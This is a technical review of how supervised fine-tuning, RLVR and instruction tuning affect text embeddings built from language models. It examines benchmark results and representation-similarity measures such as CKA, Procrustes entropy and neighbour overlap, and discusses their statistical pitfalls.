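Later work on models with known training recipes makes the guess more plausible. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on both next-token prediction and masked prediction. Without any further training, most of them improved by more than one percentage point when tested with bidirectional attention over the opening of a text. Mixed pre-training can therefore produce this benefit, but a model that shows it did not necessarily have mixed pre-training.

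Open models would allow a more direct check. Ettin's decoders were trained only with causal attention, and their data and checkpoints are public. If some of them also kept nearly the same hidden states without the causal mask, the cosine test would be weak evidence of how Mistral was trained. If they all changed as much as LLaMA-2 did, while models trained with mixed objectives stayed stable, the case that Mistral had bidirectional pre-training would be much stronger.

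## Experiments that swap the base model for its post-trained version

Chan and colleagues compared embedders built from models before and after RLVR to test whether better reasoning brings better embeddings. They found little or no gain on standard benchmarks. Other researchers have compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, usually as a side experiment in papers about search.

### Benchmark scores for RLVR and SFT pairs

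Chan and colleagues removed the causal mask without an MNTP step and averaged the last layer's hidden states. They trained on 1,603,172 examples from 11 datasets for 782 steps, with 2,048 examples per batch, which is one pass over the data.

The researchers used an existing embedder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to pick the three hard negatives for each query. Passages that closely match a query sometimes answer it, so they used only candidates that scored below 95% of the correct passage's score. For example, if the correct passage scored 0.80, a candidate had to score below 0.76.

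Updating all of the model's weights gave better embeddings than using LoRA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces, scored 46.2 on MTEB Multilingual with full training and 42.5 with LoRA.

Each cell below gives the score before and after the training stage, then the difference with its standard deviation over three seeds.

| Pair | MTEB Multilingual | MTEB Code | BRIGHT |
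|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base → Qwen3-0.6B | 53.50 → 41.47 (−12.03 ± 0.14) | 55.29 → 56.28 (+0.99 ± 0.05) | 13.06 → 13.71 (+0.65 ± 0.06) |
| **RLVR** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → SimpleRL-Zoo | 54.73 → 54.54 (−0.19 ± 0.07) | 58.98 → 58.72 (−0.26 ± 0.08) | 17.71 → 17.89 (+0.18 ± 0.04) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → SimpleRL-Zoo | 51.25 → 51.27 (+0.02 ± 0.09) | 57.41 → 57.53 (+0.12 ± 0.07) | 14.05 → 13.99 (−0.06 ± 0.05) |
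| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → ProRL | 46.19 → 46.25 (+0.06 ± 0.06) | 45.47 → 45.87 (+0.40 ± 0.07) | 9.02 → 9.47 (+0.45 ± 0.02) |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-PSR | 59.85 → 59.79 (−0.06 ± 0.05) | 63.90 → 64.57 (+0.67 ± 0.03) | 18.10 → 18.17 (+0.07 ± 0.03) |

On MTEB Multilingual, RLVR changed the score by at most 0.19 points in either direction, while the model in the SFT row lost 12 points. That model gained slightly on code and on BRIGHT.

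### Whether the RLVR effect is null

Chan and colleagues call the RLVR result a "null effect" and describe the embedders in each pair as performing "statistically identically". The second description is too strong. With three seeds, the usual t-test divides the mean difference $\Delta$ by its standard error and compares the result with 4.30:

$$\frac{|\Delta|}{s/\sqrt{3}}>4.30\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{|\Delta|}{s}>2.48$$

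Here $s$ is the standard deviation, taken to be that of the three seed-by-seed differences. Six of the twelve RLVR differences pass this test, four gains and two losses. Running twelve tests makes it more likely that some pass by chance, and the Bonferroni correction for this raises the threshold for $|\Delta|/s$ to about 8.9. Two differences still pass easily, each at more than 22 times its standard deviation: the gain of 0.67 on code for Qwen3-4B and the gain of 0.45 on BRIGHT for ProRL.

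These two gains are therefore unlikely to be noise from the contrastive training, which is the only noise the seeds measure. Each pair has a single RLVR checkpoint, and a second RLVR run from the same starting model might have moved the scores differently. Even so, three seeds are better than the norm. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) notes that papers reporting MTEB results commonly omit statistical significance.

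The gains are also small in practical terms. The gain on code is about 1% of the starting score. The gain on BRIGHT is 5%, but the starting score is very low compared with that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same number of parameters and scores almost twice as high. The choice between LoRA and full training has an effect of about the same size. On MTEB Multilingual, ProRL scored 0.39 points below its starting model with LoRA and 0.06 points above it with full training. The LoRA scores are reported without a spread, so the gap with LoRA could be partly noise.

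Averaged over the four pairs, the differences are −0.04 on MTEB Multilingual, +0.23 on code and +0.16 on BRIGHT. The gains are on code and reasoning, as one would expect if RLVR helps most on material like its training data, but four pairs are too few to establish the pattern. The results support only the claim that RLVR brought no large gain and no gain that held across all the pairs, which is narrower than calling the result "null".

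### What the RLVR pairs started from

Chan and colleagues say they focus on models where RLVR starts directly from a base model, but only the two Qwen2.5 pairs fit that description. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been through SFT, and Qwen3-4B is a finished chat model with an optional visible chain of reasoning. All the differences of 0.40 points or more come from the pairs that start from these two models, while no score in the Qwen2.5 pairs changed by more than 0.26 points.

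The Qwen3-4B pair is a particularly poor test of whether better reasoning helps. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) is a method that Zhu, Xia and colleagues introduced in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, while PSR only rewards correct ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues compare it to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

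Training Qwen3-4B with PSR on 7,500 mathematics problems, in the model's non-reasoning mode, did not improve its mathematics. On two of the three test sets, the model became clearly less likely to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts. Training that only penalised wrong answers worked far better, reaching 94.0% on the MATH test set, close to the 94.5% that the original model achieves in its reasoning mode. The largest RLVR gain in the table, on code, came from PSR, so improved reasoning is unlikely to explain it.

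A more successful RLVR run on Qwen3-4B would also be hard to interpret. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models, including the 4B version, in non-reasoning mode with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. As accuracy rose, the answers grew longer and the models' internal activations shifted towards those of the reasoning mode. Much of the improvement came from activating an ability the models already had. A change in the embeddings after such training might therefore reflect only the model's shift towards reasoning mode.

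### How Qwen trained the SFT control

The contrast between SFT and RLVR rests on one model, Qwen3-0.6B, and "SFT" describes its training only loosely. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers distilled their smaller models from larger ones. They first fine-tuned each small model on the larger models' answers, which is SFT in the ordinary sense. They then had the small model write its own answers and trained it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

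The large models had been through four stages of training: fine-tuning on reasoning traces, RLVR, further fine-tuning, and a broad round of reinforcement learning. The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, and some of its rewards came from a model trained on human preferences. Qwen3-0.6B therefore indirectly inherited some of the effects of RLVR and preference training. The 12-point loss reflects the combined effect of all this training, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

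It is also puzzling that such a large loss appears on only one benchmark. The spread of 0.14 rules out an unlucky seed. If the conversion had failed on this model, the code and BRIGHT scores should have fallen too, but they changed by +0.99 and +0.65, not much more than the largest RLVR changes. MTEB Multilingual covers far more languages and kinds of task than the other two benchmarks, so the damage may lie in particular languages or in tasks other than retrieval. Scores for each task would show where, but Chan and colleagues give only the average.

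A second SFT pair could easily be compared. Chan and colleagues also built embedders from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning traces. They used the two embedders to compare internal representations, but published benchmark scores only for the one built from the DeepSeek model. Scoring the other would show whether a large loss on MTEB Multilingual is typical of SFT or specific to Qwen3-0.6B.

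Qwen's model card lists Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the parent of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so the developers also started from the base version. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of synthetic training data and checkpoint merging, but none that start from the post-trained version. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 64.3 on MTEB Multilingual, almost 11 points above the embedder that Chan and colleagues built from the same base model. Its training used about 150 million synthetic pairs in the first stage and 19 million more examples in the second. The effect of post-training on embeddings trained on that much data remains unknown.

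### Base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5

Zhang, Bi and Guo (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*, tested eight 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Six of them are the base and instruct versions of three models: a general model, one further pre-trained on code, and one further pre-trained on mathematics.

Before any contrastive training, the researchers made embeddings with a one-word prompt and tested them on six text-retrieval datasets and ten code-retrieval datasets. They then trained each model with LoRA on MS MARCO and tested it on held-out queries from the same collection. The first two columns give nDCG@10, and the last gives MRR, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

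| Pair (base → instruct) | Text retrieval, no training | Code retrieval, no training | MS MARCO, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 → 32.2 | 19.6 → 17.4 | 42.3 → 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37.6 → 39.0 | 29.9 → 31.4 | 41.9 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.3 → 27.7 | 15.7 → 20.6 | 41.5 → 41.3 |

Without further training, instruction tuning lowered the general model's average score and raised the averages of the two specialised ones. Scores on single datasets changed much more than the averages. The general model lost 20 points on matching questions to database queries and gained 14 on matching web searches to Python functions. Some of these changes probably reflect how well each version follows the prompt, which asks for a single word in lower case and uses each model's chat format.

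After training, the two versions of each model scored within 0.2 points of each other. The test had enough queries (6,980) to detect modest differences, since the mathematics model scored 0.8 points lower than the general one and that difference was statistically significant. The result is therefore good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version perform equally well on this task. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, because the models were tested on the kind of query they had just trained on.

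Zhang, Bi and Guo also conclude that long reasoning harms retrieval, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 41.3 after training and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.3. But DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 41.5, so most of the 1-point gap was already present in the mathematics model. The reasoning model scored only 0.2 points lower than Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training, and before training it scored 3 points higher on text and 2 points higher on code.

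This corrected comparison also bears on the SFT control, because DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and that training did almost no harm to English passage retrieval. Fine-tuning on reasoning evidently does not always cause a loss like the 12-point one in Qwen3-0.6B, at least on this kind of task.

### Retrievers that take instructions

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a base and an instruct model look alike. *Promptriever* (2024) describes a retriever trained to adjust its results to detailed instructions, such as a request to exclude certain kinds of document. One experiment applied the same recipe to Llama 3.1 and to its instruct version:

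| Test | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 13 standard retrieval datasets (nDCG@10) | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| MS MARCO (MRR) | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| FollowIR, change in ranking when the instruction changes (p-MRR) | +11.3 | +9.8 |
| InstructIR (nDCG@10) | 85.5 | 89.9 |
| InstructIR, robustness | 41.6 | 57.8 |

The robustness score uses each query's worst result across several instructions, so one badly handled instruction lowers it. The two models are nearly equal on standard retrieval, but the instruct version scores 16 points higher on robustness.

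Instruction tuning may not account for the whole 16 points, since the same recipe scored 63.1 on Llama 2 and 58.8 on Mistral, neither of which the paper labels as an instruct version. The recipe may have suited Llama 3.1 badly because it reused the training settings from Llama 2 unchanged. On FollowIR, which also tests the use of instructions, the base version of Llama 3.1 did slightly better than the instruct version.

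*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) offers weaker evidence. In its tests, a Promptriever built on the instruct version of Llama 3 8B had nearly twice the nDCG@10 of Lion, a retriever built on the base version, and the paper suggests instruction tuning as one possible reason. But Promptriever's contrastive data also contained instructions, along with negatives designed to make the model follow them. The gap on standard retrieval almost disappears in the Llama 3.1 experiment, which removes this difference in data.

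*Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) offers a more direct sign of what instruction tuning changes. Its method takes the attention weights that a language model assigns to each part of a text when given a question, and passes them to a separate embedder. Weights from instruction-tuned models helped the embedder much more than weights from their base versions. The base models' attention to the text barely changed when the question changed, except for Llama on one dataset. This difference would not show up in embeddings of documents encoded without a question.

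### Preference training

None of these swaps isolates the effect of RLHF or DPO. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder comes closest, because its developers used SFT and then DPO. Together, the two stages changed its trained MS MARCO score by only 0.1 points, but this doesn't show the effect of each stage, since a small gain from one could have cancelled a small loss from the other. Passage retrieval also has little to do with the qualities that preference training is meant to improve.

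Chan and colleagues list a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on chat data among their models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Open-ended chat rarely has answers that a program can check, so the reward may well have come from a learned model of preferences. They compared only the internal representations of this model and its base, and did not turn the pair into embedders.

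This design therefore does not test how preference training affects embeddings, and the near-zero differences for RLVR do not show what that effect would be. Applying the same recipe to the Olmo 3 "Think" checkpoints from before and after DPO would separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT.

### What an equal score can mean

A base model and its post-trained version can score the same after conversion to embedding models because post-training changed nothing, because the benchmark does not measure what changed, or because the contrastive training overwrote the change.

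Instruction tuning can change a model's embeddings. Before any embedding training, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version differed by up to 20 points on single datasets, even though the two models later tied on MS MARCO. Chan and colleagues found that RLVR also changes which hidden states lie closest to one another.

A benchmark can easily miss a real change. The two versions of Llama 3.1, for example, would have looked interchangeable on BEIR alone. Reasoning models pose a further problem because an embedder encodes a question in one pass, without writing out a solution. If RLVR mostly improves the steps a model writes before it answers, a vector computed before those steps could stay the same. Zhang, Bi and Guo raise this possibility for their long-reasoning model but lacked the resources to test it. LLM2Vec-Gen, which trains a question's vector to predict the model's answer,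 does report gains on BRIGHT.

There are also good reasons to suspect overwriting. In the experiments on Qwen2.5, the eight models' scores spanned 14 points on text retrieval before training and one point on MS MARCO afterwards, though the change of test accounts for some of that. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), the paper behind GritLM, compares three unrelated backbones and finds that embedding quality before fine-tuning does not predict quality after it. GPT-J gave better embeddings than Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, but Mistral-7B gave the best of the three afterwards. Chan and colleagues also trained heavily. They updated all the weights and used about three times as many labelled examples as the supervised version of LLM2Vec.

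The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B still differed by 12 points after contrastive training, so this training does not erase every difference between models. The design can detect a large change in a model, and because results varied little between seeds, it can also detect some small ones. RLVR may still have had an effect that the contrastive training removed.

Training curves for both models would help to answer this. An initial gap that later closes would suggest overwriting, while curves that coincide throughout would suggest that the benchmark never depended on what post-training changed. The curves should come from linear probes refitted at each step, because cosine scores are unreliable before conversion.

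## Measurements of similarity between a model before and after training

Chan and colleagues studied what RLVR had changed inside the models they converted by comparing hidden states before and after conversion. Their method, hierarchical representation similarity analysis (HRSA), uses five measures that cover three levels: whether two models keep the same information in the same dimensions, whether they arrange texts in the same shape, and whether one linear classifier works on both.

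### The five measures

All five measurements use two tables of hidden states, $\mathbf{X}$ from the model before training and $\mathbf{Y}$ from the model after it. Each table has $N$ rows, one per token, and $D$ columns, one per dimension. Row $i$ represents the same token in both tables.

Dimension-wise correlation compares each column of $\mathbf{X}$ with the same column of $\mathbf{Y}$, after subtracting each column's average:

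$$\rho_j=\frac{\mathbf{X}_{:j}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}_{:j}}{\lVert\mathbf{X}_{:j}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{Y}_{:j}\rVert}$$

The average of $\rho_j$ over all dimensions is close to 1 if every dimension has kept its role.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis allows for a rotation or reflection. It finds the matrix $O^*$ that brings $\mathbf{X}$ closest to $\mathbf{Y}$:

$$O^*=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\lVert\mathbf{X}O-\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2$$

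Chan and colleagues look at the structure of this matrix and ignore how well it fits. If each row has a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, every dimension of one model matches one dimension of the other. If the entries are spread out, each dimension has become a mixture of many. Inverse row entropy turns this into a number from 0 (complete mixing) to 1 (one-to-one):

$$H_{\text{inv}}=1-\frac{S_1+\dots+S_D}{D\log D},\qquad S_i=-\sum_{j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

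Here $p_{ij}$ is the square of the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $O^*$, and $S_i$ is the entropy of row $i$, which is larger when the row is spread more evenly.

Linear CKA works with the similarities between tokens instead of the dimensions. With the column averages subtracted from both tables, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{Y}^{\top}\mathbf{X}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert\mathbf{Y}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F}$$

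where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two long lists, each of which contains one model's dot products for every pair of tokens.

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at each token's closest companions. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ tokens whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to token $i$ in the first model, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the same for the second. The overlap is

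$$\tilde{s}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{|N_k^X(i)\cup N_k^Y(i)|}$$

The last measure is a cross-model linear probe. Chan and colleagues fitted a probe to the first model's vectors, froze it and applied it to the second model's vectors. If the probe remains accurate, both models encode the relevant information in the same directions.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Changes it detects |
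|---|---|---|
| Dimension-wise correlation | Stretching of single dimensions | Any rotation, even a swap of two dimensions |
| Procrustes with inverse row entropy | Swaps and sign flips of dimensions | Rotations that mix dimensions |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and changes of overall scale | Unequal stretching, mainly along directions with high variance |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Rotations, overall scale and movements that leave the closest tokens the same | Changes in which tokens are closest |
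| Cross-model probe | Changes in directions that the probe does not use | Changes in the directions it does use, including rotations |

### A rotation and a stretch

Suppose a model has two dimensions and gives four tokens the hidden states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. Training then rotates these states by 90 degrees, so they become $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Across the four tokens, the first coordinate was $(1,-1,0,0)$ and is now $(0,0,-2,2)$. The correlation between its old and new values is 0, and the same is true of the second coordinate. The distances between tokens have not changed, so CKA is 1.

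| Change between the two models | Mean correlation | Inverse row entropy | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| First dimension stretched fourfold | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

Chan and colleagues describe their levels as increasingly abstract, but passing a test at one level does not guarantee passing at another. The stretch scores perfectly on matching dimensions but poorly on shape. The 90-degree rotation has a perfect CKA, but a probe that uses the sign of the first dimension to distinguish the first token from the second fails after the rotation, because that dimension is now zero for both. Chan and colleagues prove that the cross-model probe is sensitive in this way. When a probe fails to transfer, the information may therefore have moved, and only a probe refitted to the second model can show whether it is still there.

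### Results for the SFT and RLVR pairs

The SFT comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the Qwen model on reasoning traces. The RLVR comparison is between that distilled model and ProRL, which Nvidia made by training the distilled model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues recorded the hidden state of every token at every layer, before any pooling.

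For the measures of dimensions and shape, the main comparison used solutions to hard competition problems in mathematics. Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning for 57 problems, another model checked the answers, and 32 solutions passed. The solutions are long and contain many tokens, but tokens from the same solution are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of tokens. The probes classified news articles from the AG News collection by topic.

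Chan and colleagues present the CKA and probe results as charts. CKA dropped under SFT and stayed high under RLVR. The topic probe also transferred better from the distilled model to ProRL than from Qwen2.5-Math to the distilled model. They give exact figures for neighbour overlap, averaged across layers:

| Pair | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, backbones | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
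| SFT, embedders | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| RLVR, backbones | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| RLVR, embedders | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |

Two lists of five neighbours that share three tokens have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. The RLVR value at $k=5$ therefore corresponds to roughly three shared neighbours out of five, and the SFT value to about one shared neighbour for every two tokens.

The RLVR pair has a high CKA but only a moderate overlap of nearest neighbours, which is possible because CKA depends mostly on large distances. If the tokens formed two distant clusters, one of equations and one of ordinary prose, shuffling the positions inside each cluster would hardly affect CKA but would replace most of the nearest neighbours. Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves the global shape and reorganises local neighbourhoods, perhaps by grouping related reasoning steps, though they did not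 test that explanation.

Chan and colleagues also call the local change irreversible because contrastive training did not undo it. The evidence shows only that this particular contrastive training left the overlap at about 0.45. They also give no baseline for how much of the gap comes from the conversion itself. Two embedders built from one backbone with different random seeds would also disagree about some neighbours, and they had the seeds to measure this. Long mathematical solutions repeat symbols and phrases many times, so a token can have dozens of almost equally close neighbours. A slight movement could then change the top five without any meaningful reorganisation. The higher overlap at $k=50$ fits this explanation, although longer lists also share more members by chance.

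### Whether RLVR keeps features one-to-one

Chan and colleagues write that prolonged RLVR gives a Procrustes matrix that is nearly a permutation, meaning that dimensions match almost one-to-one. Their figures for ProRL contradict this. On the mathematical solutions, inverse row entropy was 0.108 for the SFT backbones and 0.161 for the ProRL backbones. It was 0.142 for the SFT embedders and 0.863 for the ProRL embedders. Only the ProRL embedders come close to a one-to-one match.

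To interpret these numbers, it helps to know what chance would give. These models have hidden states of 1,536 dimensions, and for a random rotation the expected value is

$$H_{\text{inv}}\approx 1-\frac{\psi(D/2+1)-\psi(3/2)}{\log D}\approx 0.10$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. The SFT backbones are thus barely distinguishable from a random rotation, and the ProRL backbones are not far above one. A value of 0.161 corresponds to each dimension being spread over about 470 others, and 0.863 to a spread over about three.

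The one-to-one description suits most of the other RLVR pairs better. Chan and colleagues also repeated the analysis on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

| Pair | Mathematics: backbones | Mathematics: embedders | MMLU-Pro: backbones | MMLU-Pro: embedders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → R1-Distill | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| RLVR: R1-Distill-1.5B → ProRL | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
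| RLVR: Qwen2.5-1.5B → SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RLVR: Qwen2.5-0.5B → SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RLVR: Qwen3-4B → PSR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same two ProRL backbones score 0.16 on mathematics and 0.83 on exam questions. Either RLVR mixed the dimensions mainly for the kind of text it trained on, or the mathematical texts do not vary enough to determine the rotation. The second possibility is a weakness of the measure, because Procrustes analysis hardly penalises errors in directions where the hidden states vary little. Noise can therefore determine how those directions are mapped, yet inverse row entropy counts every dimension equally. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because dimension-wise correlation also shows the clearest drift in the ProRL pair. Fitting the rotation separately on two halves of the texts would show how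 stable it is.

Another pair comes from the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on chat data, possibly with a reward from a model of human preferences. The similarity between the pair's backbones is 0.63 on mathematics and 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, within the range of the RLVR pairs. Because this is only one model and the source of its reward is uncertain, the result is weak evidence about preference training in general.

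### Manifold realignment

Chan and colleagues use "manifold" for the shape that a model's hidden states form, and "manifold realignment" for the way contrastive training makes two models more similar again. They followed one pair, the distilled model and ProRL, through conversion. Similarity between the two rose for about 200 steps and then levelled off, while neighbour overlap declined.

Comparing embedders can therefore miss a difference between their backbones. A researcher who compared only the finished ProRL embedders would find their dimensions well matched and might wrongly conclude that RLVR had never changed them.

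On the mathematical texts, however, only the ProRL pair became much more aligned. The other three RLVR pairs became less aligned, and the PSR pair fell from 0.81 to 0.59. In those cases the conversion added a difference that was small or absent in the backbones. The SFT pair barely changed on mathematics but rose from 0.22 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, so whether realignment appears depends partly on the texts used.

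Some of the apparent realignment could again come from the measure. If contrastive training spreads the vectors' variance over more directions, Procrustes analysis can determine the rotation more reliably, and inverse row entropy may rise even if the features have not moved back. Reporting effective rank alongside inverse row entropy would help check this.

Good alignment also does not guarantee similar performance. On MMLU-Pro, the embedders built from Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-0.6B have an inverse row entropy of 0.92, but their scores on MTEB Multilingual differ by 12 points.

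### Whether the training runs were comparable

The two main pairs differ in their starting models as well as in the type of training. DeepSeek's fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write long chains of reasoning, while ProRL's training started from a model that already wrote them. One would therefore expect the earlier stage to change more on texts made of such reasoning, whichever algorithm each stage used.

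The fine-tuning also changed more of the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that were identical before and after training, at the precision used to store them. The R1 distillation left 2.8% unchanged, compared with 38.4% for ProRL. They list the distilled model's starting point only as "Qwen-1.5B", so the 2.8% figure is correct only if they used the right base. ProRL was a long run, with over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. A shorter run on mathematics from the same starting model left 53.8% of the weights unchanged.

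*PRISM* (2026) measures how far a model's weights move during training, which a count of unchanged weights does not show. The models it studies went through mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on mathematics, code, science and general web text, and then RLVR. In the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, mid-training moved the weights by 17.5% of their overall size and RLVR by 0.03%, a ratio of about 580. In Nemotron-H the ratio was about 370. Linear CKA between the checkpoints before and after RLVR was above 0.999 at every layer in Granite, Nemotron-H and Llama 3.1. The finding that RLVR preserves the overall shape of the representations therefore extends beyond Qwen, but this is unsurprising given how little the weights changed.

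A fairer comparison would start both kinds of training from one model and stop when they had achieved the same thing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained copies on the same prompts, some with SFT on answers from a stronger model and some with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task. They then compared models with similar accuracy on the new task, using random Wikipedia paragraphs that had nothing to do with the training. Their measure was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models:

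$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar{K}_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar{K}_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{L}$ contain each model's centred similarities between texts, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for pairs of close neighbours and 0 otherwise. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the starting model, and those trained by SFT scored 0.56. The difference between the two methods therefore remains when the models have the same starting point and accuracy. This is the best evidence that the result of Chan and colleagues is not just due to their choice of models.

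SFT need not restructure a model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much a model forgets depends on how far its answers on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small image-classification experiment, they trained one model by reinforcement learning and a second by SFT on the first model's outputs, and the second forgot no more than the first. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can train it on answers it would rarely give.

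*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares plain SFT, RLVR and SFT with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The penalised version fell between the other two in how much it shifted the representation of concepts. So part of what HRSA attributes to the choice of algorithm probably reflects the size of the change. To separate the two effects, a researcher could save several checkpoints during the R1 fine-tuning and compare ProRL with the checkpoint whose answers had moved equally far from the starting model's.

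### Weaknesses of linear CKA

Much of the case that RLVR preserves the shape of the hidden states rests on CKA, which has well-known problems. One is that a few directions can decide the score. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) breaks linear CKA down by principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by variance:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

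Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the components in the two models, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are vectors of the tokens' positions along those components, scaled to unit length. When the components match, their variances are squared, so the largest components count far more than the rest. Suppose both models have one component with 90% of the variance and ten others with 1% each. If the large component matches perfectly and the ten small ones don't match at all, CKA is still $8100/8110$, or about 0.999.

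This is close to what happens in the models that Chan and colleagues compared. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that some hidden-state values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B peak at 30 to 40. In models with such large values, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. A high CKA between two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models may therefore reflect little more than agreement on these components.

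*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deals with the problem by removing the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. Neighbour overlap has a similar problem when it uses cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one to five dimensions account for most of the variation in cosine similarity in the models it covers, and it recommends standardising every dimension first. HRSA's standard measures include neither correction, but both would require little extra computation.

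CKA also overestimates similarity when there are few texts and many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, its value is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{D}{N+D}$$

With 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score of about 0.95 for two unrelated sets of random vectors. Random vectors with so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so each text is similar only to itself in both models, and this shared pattern raises the score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) demonstrates the effect and finds that a debiased version of CKA largely removes it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends the same correction.

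*PRISM* used only 200 texts of each kind, and CKA is biased upward when it is computed from few rows, so the paper's values need a baseline. The baseline must be well below 0.95, since some comparisons in the same paper scored 0.63 or lower. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions than random vectors do, which reduces the bias. Chan and colleagues' results are less affected because they compared individual tokens, which gives many more rows.

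Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a correction that works for any measure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the rows of one table so that tokens no longer correspond, recompute the score many times, and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero. If the new zero is at 0.95, a raw score of 0.998 becomes 0.96 and one of 0.97 becomes 0.40. They also warn against searching all pairs of layers for the best match, because the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs.

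Neighbour measures have a much lower chance level than global measures. Neighbour overlap is the share of a text's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For unrelated models it should average $k/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of texts, regardless of the number of dimensions. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models, most of the apparent agreement in global measures disappeared after calibration, but significant agreement between neighbourhoods remained. This makes neighbour overlap the safer choice for small collections of texts.

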